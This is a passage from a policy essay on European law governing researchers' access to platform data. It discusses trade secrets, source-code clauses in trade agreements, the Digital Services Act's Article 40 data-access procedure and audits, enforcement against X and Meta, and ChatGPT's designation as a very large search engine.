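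Ausloos and colleagues also cite an American case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, but they overstate its effect in saying that it essentially legalised scraping in the United States. The appeals court's 2022 decision concerned a law against computer hacking. Scraping can still breach a contract, and later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of use.

### Trade secrets

Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A ranking algorithm can meet all three conditions. Bodo and colleagues warned that its owner could then forbid others to access or copy it without permission, and that the directive exempted journalists "but not academics".

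This was too pessimistic. Article 3(1)(b) allows anyone, whether a journalist, an academic or a competitor, to acquire a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a publicly available product. Article 5, which the 2017 paper cites for the journalists' exemption, protects freedom of expression and information in general and mentions the media as an example. Academics can invoke that freedom too, and Ausloos and colleagues point out that the European Court of Human Rights gives academic researchers a high level of protection under it.

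A feed that runs on a company's servers may not be a "product or object" under Article 3(1)(b) of the directive. The article also covers products in the researcher's lawful possession, but only if the researcher has no valid legal duty to limit what they find out. The directive's recitals accept that a contract can restrict reverse engineering, so terms of use may matter here too. The directive posed little risk to Robin, because a post that Facebook has already shown to a user is hardly secret. It matters more to people who want to read the code, but Article 3(1)(b) does not oblige a company to show it to them.

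### Source code in trade agreements

Governments could pass laws requiring companies to open their code to auditors, but in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), Kristina Irion, one of the 2017 authors, argued that trade agreements are making such laws harder to pass. Agreements among Pacific countries, between the United States and its neighbours, and between the EU and Japan or the United Kingdom forbid governments from requiring access to source code owned by companies from the other parties.

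The agreements contain exceptions that generally let courts, competition authorities and some regulators demand code in particular cases. A review like the one in which American academics found the code behind Volkswagen's emissions cheating could qualify, if an authority had ordered it. Irion objects that these exceptions serve public bodies investigating specific cases. They do not cover a general law that requires independent audits before anyone suspects wrongdoing, or one that gives academics and journalists access. A government could still defend such a law under the agreements' broader public-interest exceptions, but it would have to prove its case with few settled international standards on auditing algorithms to support it.

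Irion argues that a law requiring companies to give researchers access to an API could also breach the clause, because APIs are written in source code too. This argument is weaker, since a researcher who queries an API receives data and never sees the code that produced them. Irion herself recommends APIs as a way to examine an algorithm without access to its source code. Her case is much stronger for code audits than for the kinds of access that researchers use most.

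Supporters of the clauses want to prevent forced technology transfer, in which a country makes foreign companies reveal valuable technology before they can sell or invest there. A company that hands its code to a ministry may later find a local rival using it. The Datasphere Initiative's *Negotiating competing interests in the Datasphere* notes that the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, has no such clause, so its members can still demand code.

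The concern is legitimate, but it does not explain why the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom put the clause into agreements with one another, since none of them is accused of the practice. According to Irion, they want a template for negotiations with other countries. She adds that international rules on copyright and trade secrets already protect software. A narrower clause could address forced transfer and still allow audits. The Pacific agreement, for example, covers only mass-market software and applies when a government makes access to the code a condition of selling or using the software.

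The e-commerce text that negotiators at the World Trade Organization settled in July 2024 does not include the clause, but it remains in bilateral agreements. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the clause could severely limit the EU's ability to audit software despite the exceptions for public authorities.

### Research exceptions on paper and in a university

Bodo and colleagues asked governments to write clearer research exceptions into data protection, intellectual property and contract law, and to define which safeguards are sufficient. They wanted the law to distinguish academic research with public results from research that companies do in private. They also asked whether a company's terms of use should be able to make research into its algorithms illegal.

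Researchers were to agree on principles of responsible research with data protection authorities, judges and ethicists. The authors admitted that common principles might restrict academic freedom. But they could also help researchers legally, because the GDPR's flexibility on broad consent depends on "recognised ethical standards".

Copyright law has come closest to meeting these requests. Its exception covers only research organisations and cultural institutions, and contracts cannot override it. The GDPR's exceptions are broad, but several depend on national law, so a study across five countries may have to meet five sets of conditions. Trade secrets law still has no exception specifically for research.

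To find out how researchers fared under these rules, Ausloos and colleagues surveyed staff at the University of Amsterdam in late 2022 and interviewed 12 researchers and four data stewards, who advise colleagues on managing data. Of the 274 people who completed the survey, 46% had recently worked on a project that relied on digital data from an outside organisation. Of these projects, 53% had faced restrictions or conditions, and 35% had not obtained all the data they needed. Legal reasons were the most common explanation, at 24%, ahead of organisational and technical ones.

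The lack of data affected the research in 71% of the projects that fell short. In about a fifth of the answers about its effects, respondents said the research had become impossible. These last figures come from at most a few dozen people, all of whom chose to answer the survey.

The authors concluded that the university was not full of "data-deprived researchers". They also suggested another explanation, that researchers may have stopped proposing projects they expected to fail. A survey about recent projects cannot detect projects that were never proposed.

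Some obstacles were inside the university. One data steward said there was essentially "one lawyer" to consult about data agreements, and negotiating a contract could take two or three months. Another, who had no legal training, had to work out the new EU copyright rules on text and data mining alone. The exception in those rules is of little use to researchers if nobody in their faculty can explain it. Ausloos and colleagues recommended more legal staff, training and written guidance.

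They also examined 16 EU laws on data and digital services for provisions that researchers could use. Many helped indirectly, such as by requiring public reports or giving people the rights that make data donation possible. Only Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gave researchers their own right to demand data from a company.

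## From the case for a legal right of access to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

In 2017 Bodo and colleagues did not expect personalised media to face the kinds of disclosure rules, audits or stress tests that banks face for the foreseeable future. But in 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges the largest platforms to commission an independent audit every year and to give researchers access to data.

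Researchers soon needed the new law more, because companies were withdrawing the access they had granted voluntarily. Twitter ended free research access to its API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Lessons from pollution and health records

Two IViR researchers, Jef Ausloos and Paddy Leerssen, had worked with Pim ten Thije on how to design such a law. They wrote *Operationalizing Research Access in Platform Governance* (2020) for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions. The report separated two problems and took a model for each from an industry that already had to open its records.

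The first problem is that a company has strong reasons to oppose, avoid and obstruct scrutiny. The model for addressing this was the European pollutant register. Large industrial plants must report how much of each listed pollutant they release, and national authorities check the figures. Anyone can look them up, and a plant's operator cannot refuse access to a particular reader.

The second problem is that companies hesitate to share information that could be traced back to individuals. The report's model for addressing this is Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data. A researcher applies to Findata instead of to each hospital. Findata decides on the application, gathers and links the records, and lets the researcher analyse them in a secure computing environment. The two models suggest that platforms should have a binding duty to disclose data, with a public body between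 the company and the researcher deciding who may see what, and how.

This is also why IViR's summary of the report could state that the GDPR "needn't stand in the way". The GDPR lets a company process personal data when a law obliges it to, and its research exceptions can cover the researchers' use of that data. A platform will struggle to argue that nobody can lawfully study its feeds if Finnish researchers can lawfully study patient records.

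The analogy is imperfect because pollution figures contain no personal data and Finnish hospitals have little interest in obstructing medical research. Platforms hold sensitive records and also have a strong motive to withhold them, and neither model had been tried on both problems at once.

### An application under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Suppose a team at the University of Amsterdam wants to know whether, before an election, Facebook's feed showed false stories about the minister to some groups of voters more than others.

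To get the stories themselves, the team first applies directly to Meta, Facebook's owner, under paragraph 12, which covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts on public pages. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), published by the Commission's research service, the team must be independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding, protect the data and request only what its research needs. Both universities and non-profit groups can apply. Meta must give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible.

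But Meta also judges the application. If it refuses, the team can complain to a national authority or to the Commission, though the Commission looks for signs of systematic breaches and does not rule on individual cases. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. Claes de Vreese, who was on the 2017 team, co-wrote the paper.

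Public posts do not show who saw them, so the team also needs paragraph 4, which covers data that platforms do not make public. According to Seiling and colleagues, this data includes internal documents and histories of what a platform recommended to individual users. These histories are close to what Robin tried to reconstruct from the browser, and they also cover phones.

To get the data, the team has to become "vetted researchers" by applying to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises compliance with the DSA. The team's members must meet the conditions of paragraph 12, belong to a research organisation and promise to make their results public free of charge.

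Researchers must also show that the project helps people detect or understand a "systemic risk" in the EU, or assess what a platform is doing about one. The DSA lists the main risks: illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being. A study of false election stories easily meets this requirement. But researchers studying how Dutch people move between newspapers, search engines and social media, which was the question behind Robin, would have to present their project as a study of some harm.

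Meta has its EU base in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision. The team can apply there directly or go through the Dutch coordinator, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application. In its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish authority encourages EU researchers to start in their own country because it expects many applications. Most very large platforms are based in Ireland, and Seiling and colleagues worry that the authority will become a bottleneck.

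The coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send Meta a "reasoned request" for the data or to tell the team why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay. A team that applies at the start of an election campaign is therefore unlikely to have any data before the vote.

Meta then has 15 days to ask for changes, by arguing either that it does not have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Either way, it must propose an alternative. If Meta objected that exposure records would reveal how its ranking works, the coordinator could require the team to analyse them on a secured server instead of receiving a copy. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial concerns are a reason to change how researchers get the data, not a ground for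 automatic refusal. Meta can also ask for mediation, but the coordinator keeps the final decision.

None of this worked until the Commission had written the detailed rules. It published them in a delegated act on 2 July 2025 and promised researchers "unprecedented access" to internal data. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, three years after the DSA became law. The rules set up a common online portal for applications. Platforms are also expected to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but a catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can ask for data it leaves out.

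### Audits under Article 37

Under the DSA, each very large platform assesses the systemic risks of its own service. Article 37 also requires it to hire an outside firm each year to check whether it is meeting its duties under the Act, and the firm can demand any data it needs for that check. Vetted researchers, by contrast, choose their own questions but see only the data they have asked for and justified.

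An auditor paid by a platform can still find against it. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, which suggests that a bad audit alone does not change much. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports measure companies against the DSA's list of risks and do not establish whether users are safe.

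The 2017 forecast was therefore wrong about audits, but it has held up better on stress tests. Platforms write their own risk assessments, whereas supervisors set the scenarios that banks must withstand.

### Criticism from Amsterdam

IViR's researchers welcomed a legal right of access but doubted that Article 40 would be enough. Van Drunen and Noroozian (2024), in *How to design data access for researchers*, argued that platforms which can no longer refuse data may make it hard to use instead. Their example is an advertising archive that does not let researchers collect all the ads of one advertiser. Such an archive lets people find a single illegal ad but makes it hard to follow what the advertiser does over several years.

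They propose treating data access as a software product with researchers as its users. Platforms should design it around researchers' needs, revise it after feedback, supply data in time to be useful and be open about their design choices, while the various supervisors should apply the same standards. The advice is sensible, but ordinary software companies listen to users because they could otherwise lose them. Researchers who study Facebook have no other provider to switch to, so regulators have to apply the pressure. The delegated act does this in part, since under it platforms should provide codebooks and records of changes and should not restrict which analytical software researchers use.

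In 2021, while the DSA was still a draft, Leerssen warned that it would let researchers demand data from platforms but would not protect them if they collected data independently. That summer Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser plug-in recorded the political ads that volunteers saw. The final Act contains no explicit protection for scraping or for plug-ins like Robin. This leaves a practical gap even where Article 40 works well, because researchers need independent observations to check whether a platform's data are complete.

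The DSA Observatory, an IViR project that follows how the Act works in practice, brought researchers together on 28 March 2025 to prepare for the new procedure. According to Albert and Leerssen's *Workshop Report*, nearly all of them found it difficult to specify the data they wanted without knowing what platforms held. Some proposed starting with exploratory requests and refining them later, as people do with freedom of information laws. Others suggested asking former platform employees.

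Participants also feared that coordinators would routinely send them to secure environments run by the platforms. Those who had used such environments for public data found them so restrictive that they were hardly worth the effort. Participants preferred independent hosts, which the final rules allow. Their other main complaint was that only platforms could start mediation. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency still describes mediation as something platforms may request, with no equivalent for researchers who receive unusable files.

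Ausloos and de Souza (2025) make a broader criticism in *The Many Faces of Data Access*, a volume that grew out of a workshop at IViR. They argue that the number of new EU data laws can overwhelm the people the laws are supposed to help, because only well-resourced organisations have the staff to make sense of them. They also question the assumption that more data for academics is always good. Their term "academic data gaze" describes a habit, strongest in wealthy Western universities, of treating digital records as the main source of valid evidence and other people's lives as material to extract.

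The point about resources applies well to Article 40, because an applicant needs a data protection assessment, secure storage and somebody who can answer a platform's lawyers. University of Amsterdam staff had already described how scarce legal help was at the university. The objection to the data gaze is harder to turn into a rule. It also applies to Robin and to data donation, where the participants had at least agreed to take part.

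### Privacy, secrecy and academic freedom

Platforms have a serious privacy argument against giving researchers access. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic used a quiz app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed the data to a political consultancy. Under paragraph 4, researchers may receive records about people who never agreed to take part in a study and do not know about it, and those records could be as revealing as anything Robin stored.

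Some companies would rather not hand over data at all. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings with representatives of several platforms, who were reluctant to varying degrees. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platform run the tests. That would protect users and trade secrets, but researchers would have to trust the company they were investigating. Pierri and colleagues point to Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election. They say the published research made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm.

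Platforms also restrict access to data to stop AI companies from training on it without permission. This commercial concern is reasonable, but it hardly applies to a vetted team working on a secured server. The privacy argument, too, supports strict conditions more than refusal. However, a platform that runs the secure environment may be able to watch what its critics are analysing, so coordinators have good reason to prefer independent hosts.

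Tying access to systemic risk raises a question of academic freedom. Scholars normally choose their own topics, but Article 40 gives them data only for topics that lawmakers consider harmful. Van Drunen and Noroozian note that this limits what researchers can hold platforms accountable for. At the Amsterdam workshop, one researcher compared the application to a grant proposal, which people write to suit the reviewer's priorities. Participants asked whether they would lose their independence if they wrote applications to suit regulators.

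The DSA's list of systemic risks is so broad that most social scientists can fit their work into it, and a study that finds no harm still helps people understand the risk. These researchers mainly have to present their work as research on systemic risk. That is harder for a linguist interested in how slang spreads, or for anyone who wants to measure what platforms do well. How much the list covers also depends on how officials read the law. Seiling and colleagues describe systemic risk as a vague legal category that platforms are well placed to influence, and a less sympathetic coordinator could read it narrowly.

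### Enforcement up to late 2026

Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions on non-public data in late February 2026. The portal publishes an overview of each request that a coordinator sends to a platform. Applications that coordinators reject do not appear in the same way, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from the portal. Albert and Leerssen had foreseen this from the draft rules and urged researchers to publicise their own refusals. Researchers had shown interest before the procedure opened, with 116 answering a Coimisiún na Meán survey in the second quarter of 2025 about their needs and the barriers they faced.

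The Commission's enforcement has concentrated on public data. It opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to give researchers access. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for breaches that included failing to give researchers access.

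X then had to propose remedies. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the company promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms to bar eligible researchers from scraping it. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, considered the plan insufficient overall, largely because its audit measures were weak. The Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026, with some clarifications, and gave X six months to carry it out.

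The promise on scraping provides part of the protection that Leerssen found missing, at least on one platform. It would not protect a new Robin, because a person's own feed is not public data. It also may not last, because X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the company, as ABC News reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

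Meta's commitments, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the Commission's announcement. They do not settle the finding on researcher access in the same case.

Researchers can also try to enforce the law themselves. Two German organisations, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte and Democracy Reporting International, sued X for access under paragraph 12. But the EU's courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA this way, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*, a legal overview updated in October.

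Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by interpreting the word as aggregated, anonymised, numerical datasets that they have defined in advance. On that reading, the Amsterdam team could learn how many people saw a false story but not how individual feeds differed, and a sociologist could not request an internal memo explaining a change in ranking. Participants in the 2025 workshop wanted early applications to request such documents explicitly to set a precedent. The delegated act's recitals support a broader reading, since their examples include records of what individual users saw.

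On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines have sections on recommender systems, advertising, children and risk assessment, but none on researcher access under Article 40, which could have settled some of the privacy questions. Coordinators and university data protection officers therefore still have to work out the conditions case by case.

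### ChatGPT and other AI systems

In December 2025 Pierri and colleagues called for the DSA to cover chatbots, which influence how millions of people in the EU find information. The Commission partly did this in August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Bruns (2026) explains in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, that ChatGPT received this label because it now includes search and the DSA has no category for large AI services.

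Newly designated companies have four months to comply, so ChatGPT's owner, OpenAI, will have to meet both parts of Article 40 from December 2026. Paragraph 12 may yield little, because a chatbot writes each answer for one user and almost none of its output is public. Paragraph 4 is more promising, because a vetted team could ask for records showing which news sources ChatGPT cites when people ask about an election, or how its answers to the same question vary between users. OpenAI might respond that the designation covers search and not ordinary conversation, and the line between them is unclear when one answer mixes the two. Conversations can be more intimate than a news feed, so coordinators will probably insist on strict safeguards.

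The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission can demand further documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so. University researchers can read the summary but cannot apply for the documents or model access available to the Commission. To study a chatbot that has not been designated under the DSA, they must rely on simulated users, conversations that people donate or the company's voluntary cooperation.
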